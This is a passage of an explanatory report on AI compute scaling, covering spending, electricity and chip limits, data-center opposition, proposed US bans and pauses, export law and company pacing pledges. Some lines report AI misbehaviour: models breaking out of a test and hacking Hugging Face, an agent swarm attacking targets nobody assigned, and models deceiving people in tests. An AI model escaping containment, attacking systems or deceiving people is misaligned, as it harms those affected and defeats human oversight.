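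All of those company plans predate the worst of the November falls, so they don't show how the boards reacted to the falls. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. One cut would shock the stock market but affect the supply of compute much less. Even if Amazon, the largest spender, stopped buying, the four companies' total spending would fall by only about 30%, which is not quite enough to stop growth in the amount of compute they add each year.

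## Supply data: limits from electricity, chips and construction

A company with enough money still needs chips, electricity and permission to build. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that by 2030 these physical limits would probably allow a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the size of the run that produced GPT-4. The estimate did not consider whether anyone would want to pay for such a run.

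| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030 (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity across linked US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits training runs because their steps must run in sequence, and each step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips share the work. The ranges for electricity and chips are wide partly because nobody knew how much of the supply one company could get, which Epoch AI assumed to be 10% to 40%. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, then chips.

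### The 2024 forecast against the 2026 data

The electricity supply for AI has grown faster than Epoch AI expected. Its study projected that American AI data centers would grow from 3 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030. By the last quarter of 2025, AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72%, which would mean about 22 GW in the US. The worldwide estimate is based on chip sales, so it includes some chips that were not yet installed.

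Chip supply is ahead too. The study's central estimate was that one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a single run in 2030. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will pass 500 million in 2029, and a company with a fifth of that would have 100 million. Shipments show no sign of slowing yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, 65% more than in the second quarter. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the computing power it shipped doubled.

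The largest single sites have grown at a similar pace. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and more efficient chips account for the difference. Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the target of around 1.4 million that its owner set for 2026.

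If Colossus 2 spent 100 days on one training run, with its chips averaging 30% of their peak speed, it would complete about 8 × 10^27 operations. That's a twenty-fifth of the run that Epoch AI judged feasible for 2030. If the size of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would be 25 times as large by the summer of 2029.

The next few steps look slower, though. No site that Epoch AI tracks will clearly overtake Colossus 2 before October 2027. Meta's Hyperion, due to reach 3.7 million in January 2028, would be only about 2.5 times larger than Colossus 2 is now, a doubling time of about eleven months. Planned growth in power is similar. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest current site, New Carlisle in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts (MW), and the biggest planned one, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW in 2028.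 But Epoch AI counts a planned site only once construction has started, so a fast builder could still beat these dates. Even with a doubling time of eleven months, a nine-month run at the largest site could reach 2 × 10^29 operations in late 2029.

Data and latency look less pressing. Latency becomes a limit at 15 times the size of the forecast run. Natural text may run out around the end of the decade, according to the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028*, but developers now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers more than new text.

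So the 2024 forecast has held up well, and if anything it was too cautious about electricity.

### The argument from lengthening delays

Epoch AI became more pessimistic in 2025. Its argument about lead times, mentioned earlier, starts from investors' uncertainty. Nobody knows what a thousandfold larger computing budget would earn, so investors should prefer to enlarge it about tenfold at a time, put the resulting models on sale and see what they earn before paying for the next step. Each step also takes longer to build than the last, because larger orders run into slower parts of the supply chain. Epoch AI gave these estimates:

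| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

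The delay grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected the lengthening delays to postpone this to around 2035, which would lower average growth to about 1.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI listed several ways it could be wrong. Investors might learn to predict a model's earnings from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. Builders might speed up, as xAI did when it built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took up to two years. Companies could apply for permits before they had the funding, or governments could pay for a crash program. Robots and AI designers might eventually shorten construction. Epoch AI thought the added delay might be only half as long as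 it estimated, but it was confident that growth would slow.

So far OpenAI's growth has sped up instead. It plans to triple its compute spending in 2026, while the argument assumed growth of at most 2.2-fold. Individual sites are also arriving sooner than expected. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after work began. It now expects the site to be running at scale in January 2028, after about three years.

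Investors have been paying for the next step, and often the one after it, while the current one is still under construction. The assumption that they wait therefore seems to be the weak point in the argument. Paying early speeds up growth while investors remain confident, but it also means they will have committed far more money by the time they find out whether they were right.

The argument may still be correct at a larger scale. Its longest delay, for new chip factories, applies to compute investments of about $300 billion, which no AI lab has reached yet. The usual figure for construction time also leaves out the earlier stages of a project. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt sites in two years or less, but it counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) point out in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter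 Capacity Is Canceled* that it can take more than four years from buying the land to opening the data center. If companies used up their stock of prepared sites, two years would no longer be a good guide.

### Electricity

The American grid has almost no room left for large new customers. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas et al., 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that spare capacity will turn negative in 2027. Power companies add only about 15 GW a year of capacity that the grid can count on at peak demand. New data centers alone would need 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, is already about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target for 2027–28.

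New power plants won't close the gap soon. Gas turbines and the large transformers that connect them to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months, so a new gas plant takes at least four years. Then it has to join the queue for a grid connection. The median wait for a power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Data centers also wait for connections, and a utility that promised a customer 500 MW for 2027 may later say it can't deliver before 2029.

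Companies have responded by generating their own electricity, mostly from gas. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generators for AI data centers, including 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026 (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). Customers who can't get big turbines buy hundreds of smaller engines. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 of them. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders has risen from 12 to 22 in a year.

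But only about 3 GW of American data center capacity will run on power generated on site by the end of 2026. Oracle's campus for OpenAI in New Mexico shows how plans for on-site power can be delayed. In March 2026, the state refused to let the site's gas pipeline cross state land. In April, after trouble getting air permits, the developer withdrew its turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which also need gas. In May, federal regulators opened a full review of the pipeline. Oracle told investors that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to get its first power in 2029.

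Cost is unlikely to stop the switch to on-site power. A plant for a 1 GW data center costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues think a lab can earn $100 billion a year from a gigawatt, enough to repay the plant in about 20 days. That revenue estimate looks too high for a whole company, which uses some of its capacity for research. Anthropic had an estimated 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and annualized revenue approaching $45 billion by May 2026. That is at most about $32 billion per gigawatt, because its capacity grew between those dates. Even at that rate, a gigawatt would earn enough to repay its plant in about two months.

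Experts disagree about how much electricity limits AI. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats it as the tightest limit on American computing power, while Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that it is less of a bottleneck than most people think. CSIS is right that cheap grid power is scarce, but AI companies can afford electricity at prices that would bankrupt an aluminum smelter, so the scarcity delays them less than it would delay other industries.

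### Memory, packaging and labor

The memory chip shortage affects industries well beyond AI. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, and it expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, as Android Authority reported in December. AI companies could keep outbidding phone makers, but buying the other half would only double their supply. If chip sales keep growing at the current rate and each unit of computing power needs the same amount of memory, AI companies would need all of that supply within about nine months. After that, AI could grow only as fast as the memory industry improved its chips and opened new factories.

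Advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to stacks of fast memory, was one of the two main limits on chip production in 2024. Manufacturers have expanded packaging capacity enough for the computing power of chips sold to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, but not enough to meet demand. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for the equipment to arrive and the time needed to install it and get it working reliably.

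Construction labor is harder to measure. Holbrook and colleagues list it among the six main hurdles for on-site power and report that shortages are getting much worse. Higher wages can draw electricians away from other projects, but training new ones takes years.

Money therefore helps most when it can redirect supply from other buyers. It can buy memory that would have gone into phones or turbines from failed projects (a second-hand market is emerging), and it can hire electricians who would have worked on hospitals. It does much less to speed up grid connections, pipelines and new chip factories, which take years at almost any price. Shortages also raise the price of computing power, so a company that can barely finance its plans today might be unable to if prices rose further.

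### Refusals to allow construction

Local opposition can also block or delay data centers. Opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of US projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion between March and June 2025, according to Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition (Mother Jones, *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers*, 2025). Those totals include both blocked projects and short delays. A 180-day county moratorium put one $17 billion project near Atlanta on hold.

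In the spring of 2026, *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) repeated a Bloomberg report that about half of the data centers due that year would be delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object that most of those projects had been announced without financing or equipment. Over six months, their forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they rent. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts to the industry, but it checks them against satellite images, and the rapid growth in running capacity supports its view.

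On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored new limits in 40, by the count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. The most common type of limit caps a site's power, typically at 25 MW, and some limits last only 180 days. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) therefore overstates what many of the measures do when it describes all 40 as bans or halts. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six outright bans, and one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use a lot of water.

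The difference between a cap and a ban matters less for frontier AI than for ordinary data centers. A 25 MW cap leaves room for an ordinary data center but keeps out the largest training sites, since a gigawatt campus is about 40 times that size.

The votes have had little time to affect supply, and earlier local bans barely affected it. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 of these bans had delayed just three developments totaling 2.3 GW, while companies expected to open 38 GW by 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the moratoria they examined covered places with no serious projects. State law also often protects already approved projects.

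The November votes could matter more because the opposition has reached places where companies do want to build. Ohio has more than 250 data centers, and its voters approved 21 restrictions. Most sites opening in 2027 already have their permits, so the effect would be on sites opening in 2028 or later.

### State and federal moratoria

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centers. For one year, Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stops the state's environmental agency from issuing new discretionary permits for data centers of 50 MW or more, except where the application was already complete (Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* 2026). The state is to write environmental standards in the meantime. In May, large electricity users, including data centers, were waiting to connect more than 12 GW of demand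 to the state's grid. Still, none of the five largest sites that Epoch AI expects in the US is in New York.

Maine nearly acted first. Its legislature passed a freeze on data centers of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. The freeze would have stopped almost nothing, because companies were planning less than 5 MW in the state. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced bills to restrict data centers, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026).

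If Texas stopped issuing permits, developers would lose the place they now go when other states are too slow. Texas will host more of the on-site power fleet than any other state, and several developers are planning campuses there of 5 GW or more. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium. She has not yet taken office, and a ban by statute would need the legislature.

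The broadest proposal is the federal Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would immediately halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until federal safeguards were in place, and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries without comparable safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress* (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass because the Trump administration wants faster construction. Congress has not passed it, and if it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

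Even this bill would leave existing data centers running. Their owners could replace old chips with new ones, unless the rules covered that too. AI chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so American computing power could keep growing at roughly that rate inside the same buildings. Training would also stay legal under the bill, though some campaigners want to ban it.

### Where builders can go instead

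Developers can easily move to another state while most states still want the investment. The data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's moratorium would probably push investment elsewhere, and Sid Jha, who runs a climate-risk company, predicted the same in Higgins's article *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. Developers already choose states by their permit rules. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the border, but its power plant is in Mississippi, which let turbines run for up to a year without an air permit.

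Builders could also split a large project among small sites. OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for projects of 20 to 30 MW, which would fit under some of the new caps. Matching a one-gigawatt campus would take 40 sites of 25 MW, and training one model across them would need very fast connections. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW training run over about a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, so the idea is feasible in principle, but Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. Small sites are more useful for serving customers, and using them that way would free the big ones for training.

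AI companies could build some of their data centers abroad. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates should grow from about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 2 million by January 2028, more than Colossus 2 has today. The war in Iran makes the Gulf a riskier place to build, although Epoch AI thought in April that even a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the buildout. Foreign sites also need American chips, so Washington could block them with export rules, as the Sanders bill proposes. China has few spare chips to replace American ones. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2.

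All three routes work well against scattered local refusals and fairly well against a few state moratoria. They would work badly against a federal ban that also covered chip exports, because 72% of the computing power is in the country that would impose it.

### How far supply could slow growth

Shortages slow the growth of computing power but are unlikely to halt it. Even if on-site power failed completely and American data centers got only the 15 GW of dependable capacity that power companies add each year, the computing power they added would still grow about 1.4-fold a year as chips became more efficient. In practice factories and homes would take some of the 15 GW, and the rate might be lower for a few years, but total computing power would keep rising.

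Chip supply is the more likely limit, once the leading labs can no longer outgrow it by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth from then on would require global AI capex to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Without an economic transformation, growth would fall toward the 2.5-fold rate of chip sales or below. *Slowdown After 2028* expects training compute to grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, which would mean 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year if the starting rate is fivefold.

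A sudden loss of chip supply is the main exception. TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips, largely in Taiwan, and a war or blockade could close its factories there within days. Labs could keep enlarging their training runs for a while with the chips they already had. But new leading-edge factories take four to five years to build, so growth in frontier training compute could stop for several years, even if investors were willing to fund it and no law prohibited it.

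## Laws, bills and company pledges: who could order a stop

A war over Taiwan could stop frontier training without anyone intending it, but as of December 2026 no American official has clear authority to order every AI company to stop. Congress could grant that authority, and its members have proposed several bills that would grant some or all of it. Governments already have narrower powers over exports and sales, and companies can stop training voluntarily.

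The table ranks these instruments by the most that each could stop.

| Instrument | The most it could stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | All frontier training and new releases in the US | Bill in committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Work on a model that poses catastrophic risk | Proposed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Releases that skip federal testing | Proposed |
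| EU AI Act | Sale of a model in Europe | Law |
| US export controls | Transfer of a model abroad | Law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Running models, in an emergency | Proposed |
| State transparency laws | Nothing directly | Law |
| White House accord and company pledges | Whatever a company agrees to | Voluntary |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the strongest of these bills, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most kinds of thinking. The bill would make that ban permanent and also temporarily pause all "advanced" AI, and the pause would affect the industry first.

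A system generally counts as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That is a low threshold. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice as many. Colossus 2, at the speed assumed in the previous section, would pass 10^25 in about three hours. A start-up could reach it by renting around 1,900 H100s for 100 days, for about $11 million at March 2026 contract prices.

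During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Products already on sale could stay on the market. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, as quoted in Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. But the pause would halt frontier training from the first day, because the largest legal run would be about 800 times smaller than what Colossus 2 can do in 100 days.

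Researchers could still improve methods on smaller models, and Colossus 2 could finish eight runs just under the threshold every day. If better methods kept tripling the value of compute each year, it would take about six years before a model trained just under the threshold could match one trained today on 800 times as much compute. At the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress, sixfold a year, it would take a little under four years. Both estimates are probably too short, because researchers would have to find those methods without large experiments. The head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year and could lower it.

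### Where the permanent ban would begin

The ban on superintelligence would determine how far scaling could go after the pause, and its wording seems to have changed before the bill reached Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from Sanders and Casar, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That wording would have made AGI itself illegal. The introduced bill covers AI that surpasses people across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

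The later wording leaves little room for a system that equals people without surpassing them. A machine that can do everything people can will be faster at most of it, so a regulator could easily conclude that it surpasses them. Under either version, then, scaling would have to end at about the point where AGI begins.

The argument over what counts could start immediately. OpenAI released its Astra model the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

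The bill would also ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Current models can deceive people in tests, so a regulator who applied the deception clause literally could keep most new frontier models off the market indefinitely, even after the pause had ended.

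Casar also says the bill bans "AI building AI". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes the ban more narrowly, as covering models that build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. On that reading, most of what AI companies do now would remain legal, since people still direct the work.

A broader reading would slow progress considerably without restricting any chips. If AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, as METR tentatively concluded, removing it from the company's research would slow progress to about 1.2 times the old rate, a cut of nearly 40%. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli calculates, the cut would be less than a quarter.

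People who recklessly broke some of these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could lose the federal charter they would need to build advanced AI and be forced to surrender their technology for destruction. Sanders says the penalties are modeled on laws against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

### A pause without an end date

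The pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Nobody can say how long that would take. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the 2002 law that created it, but Congress assembled it largely from existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had more new rules to write, may be a better comparison. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014.

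A pause of that length, three and a half years, would leave training compute about 280 times below its trend. Officials would presumably move faster on AI than on mortgages, because so many companies would be waiting. But "fully staffed" is an odd condition for a government department, which almost always has vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or could try to end it within a few weeks by declaring the department fully staffed.

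The sponsors left data centers to a separate bill, so companies could keep installing chips while they waited. They might choose not to, since they could use the chips only to serve existing models and run small experiments.

### Bills aimed at particular models

The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk. Trahan told CNN that it "doesn't work on the voluntary system", as Scripps News reported. If officials used this power to suspend work on one model, rival companies could continue. To halt scaling, officials would have to act against each leading company or decide that any larger model was too dangerous.

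That makes it much weaker than a general pause, but perhaps more likely. It has sponsors from both parties, and lawmakers can vote for it without agreeing that AI development should stop now. After a serious accident, an official who already had the power could use it within days.

An older bill, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require federal testing before release. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives the bill's threshold as 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders bill. According to the text on Congress.wiki, one purpose of the testing is to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight.

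A company that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $123 million a day by May 2026, so the minimum fine would be less than 1% of it. Restricting releases also has a limited effect on development. A company that can't sell a model has less reason to pay for a larger one, but it can still use the model internally for AI research.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. This would help in an emergency but would not prevent developers from training new models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's legislature passed a similar requirement in 2024 as part of a broader safety bill, SB 1047, which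 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's Stop Rogue AI Act is even weaker. According to Common Dreams, it would have the federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

### Powers that governments already have

Export law gives the US government the closest thing it has to a federal power over models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department can also send a single company a letter requiring a license immediately, as it did to Nvidia in April 2025 over a chip designed for China.

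A similar order covering a model could delay its release to foreign customers. It could also disrupt work inside a lab, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export. But it would be an indirect way to limit training, and officials who used it for that purpose could expect a lawsuit.

President Trump has promised not to require permission to release new models, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of them, although it includes some national security measures. An executive order he issued in June 2026 created a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, which encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, is also voluntary.

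The states have gone further than Washington, but their laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would also have barred companies from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that provision before signing. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gives other states a reason to hesitate.

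Europe's AI Act uses the same 10^25 threshold as the Sanders bill, but for a milder purpose. It presumes that models above that level carry systemic risk and lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that refused could owe 3% of its worldwide revenue. Losing the European market would hurt a developer, but the Commission can't stop a training run in the United States.

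China's government has more control over AI releases than Washington does. Since 2023, developers of most public chatbots there have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Those rules are mostly about content and don't limit the size of training runs, but Chinese officials would face few legal obstacles to imposing such a limit.

### What the companies have promised

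Companies have promised to stop under certain conditions. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their models became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would "pause the scaling" in a similar case. Senator Bernie Sanders' office quotes all three pledges in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* and accuses the companies of taking no meaningful steps to honor them. The accusation is hard to settle because each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

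Earlier in 2026, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modeled on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. This would depend less on Anthropic's own judgment. All the leading labs would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

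Anthropic's chief executive then set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents worked together against targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worried that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

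His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

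Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with embedded evaluators. The second is harder because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI with little human involvement), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He says Anthropic has taken first steps toward following all five voluntarily.

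Amodei's main rivals supported the September call. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among the leaders at odds with Trump over government oversight. OpenAI's most concrete contribution so far is Pachocki's suggestion to measure the pace by perplexity. On September 23, two AI chief executives told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down.

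### How far pacing falls short of a halt

Amodei says plainly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

By a rough calculation, that pacing is mild, because it would delay the critical level without reducing the scaling needed to reach it. He doesn't define the level, so the calculation assumes it is the 2,000-hour time horizon, about 22 months away at the current rate. For a one-year delay, time horizons would have to grow at about 65% of their present rate, which in Whitfill's model means compute growing 2.8-fold a year instead of fivefold. For a two-year delay, compute would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year. With either delay or none, the largest training run would grow about 19-fold before models reached that level.

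A single delay achieves even less. A company that delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks and then resumed its old pace would stay six weeks behind its former trend, with about 17% less training compute than it would otherwise have had.

Outsiders can see no sign that companies slowed down after September. OpenAI followed Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and both OpenAI and Google released models in late November. METR's November figures showed no slowdown in time horizons, and Alphabet and Meta raised their spending plans in October.

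These are poor tests, however, because companies began work on the autumn's models before the first essay appeared and had ordered most of the hardware long before that. A real slowdown would appear first in the dates and sizes of new training runs, which companies rarely publish. Embedded evaluators could see this information, and that access may be their main benefit.

### The votes a ban would need

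The idea of a pause became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter. It asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Elon Musk also signed, and four months later he announced his own AI company, xAI. No leading lab announced a pause in response to the letter.

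In October 2025 the institute went further, publishing a statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it had strong public support and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. The Sanders bill would write a similar demand into law, but with no provision for lifting the ban later. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

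Trump is the biggest obstacle to a stop. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the UN General Assembly in September. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the US leads China by a lot. According to Common Dreams, he seemed unaware of the specific meaning of "superintelligence", since he was proposing it as a new name for AI in general.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. The present bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Not every Democrat supports the ban. Outside Congress, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for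 taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a more measured approach was necessary.

Unless Trump changes his mind or Congress can override him, no ban could become law before his term ends in January 2029. If progress continues at the pace METR has measured, public models would by then complete tasks that take a skilled person about two years. A weaker law could pass sooner. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up the pending oversight bills, and one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors is a Republican.

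The public is more favorable to a ban than Congress is. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64% of American adults said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is shown to be safe and controllable, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for that position, and people may give such an answer without caring enough to change their vote. The November ballots on data centers are weaker evidence of opinion about AI models than they seem. Landes argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that those voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

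A major accident could quickly change all of this. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody, yet within three months it had helped prompt several bills and change Amodei's position.

### China

An American ban would leave Chinese companies free to continue. The bill addresses this mainly by requiring the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements. The sponsors also want to use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere.

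Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington the same week Sanders introduced the bill. One result, which Amodei welcomed, was a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. It doesn't require either country to stop anything, but a small agreement can come shortly before a larger one. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for a deal on basic inspections and safety standards.

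China's government publicly favors international rules for AI but not a stop to its development. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a month later it published a plan to spread AI through most of the economy by 2030. Neither the proposal nor the plan includes a pause in development.

If only the US halted development, the frontier would probably stop advancing for a while, because Chinese developers have much less computing power. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia would take about 20 months to catch up with Colossus 2 as it is today if it grew fivefold a year, and almost three years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. A US-only ban could therefore create limited time for negotiations.

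### Ban, pacing or neither

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody knows what level of AI ability will be dangerous, so slower development would still reach it. Sanders compares AI development to racing toward a cliff, where a sensible driver brakes instead of easing off the gas. Casar adds that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it will tolerate. Supporters can also point out that the people asking for trust admit they don't fully control their models.

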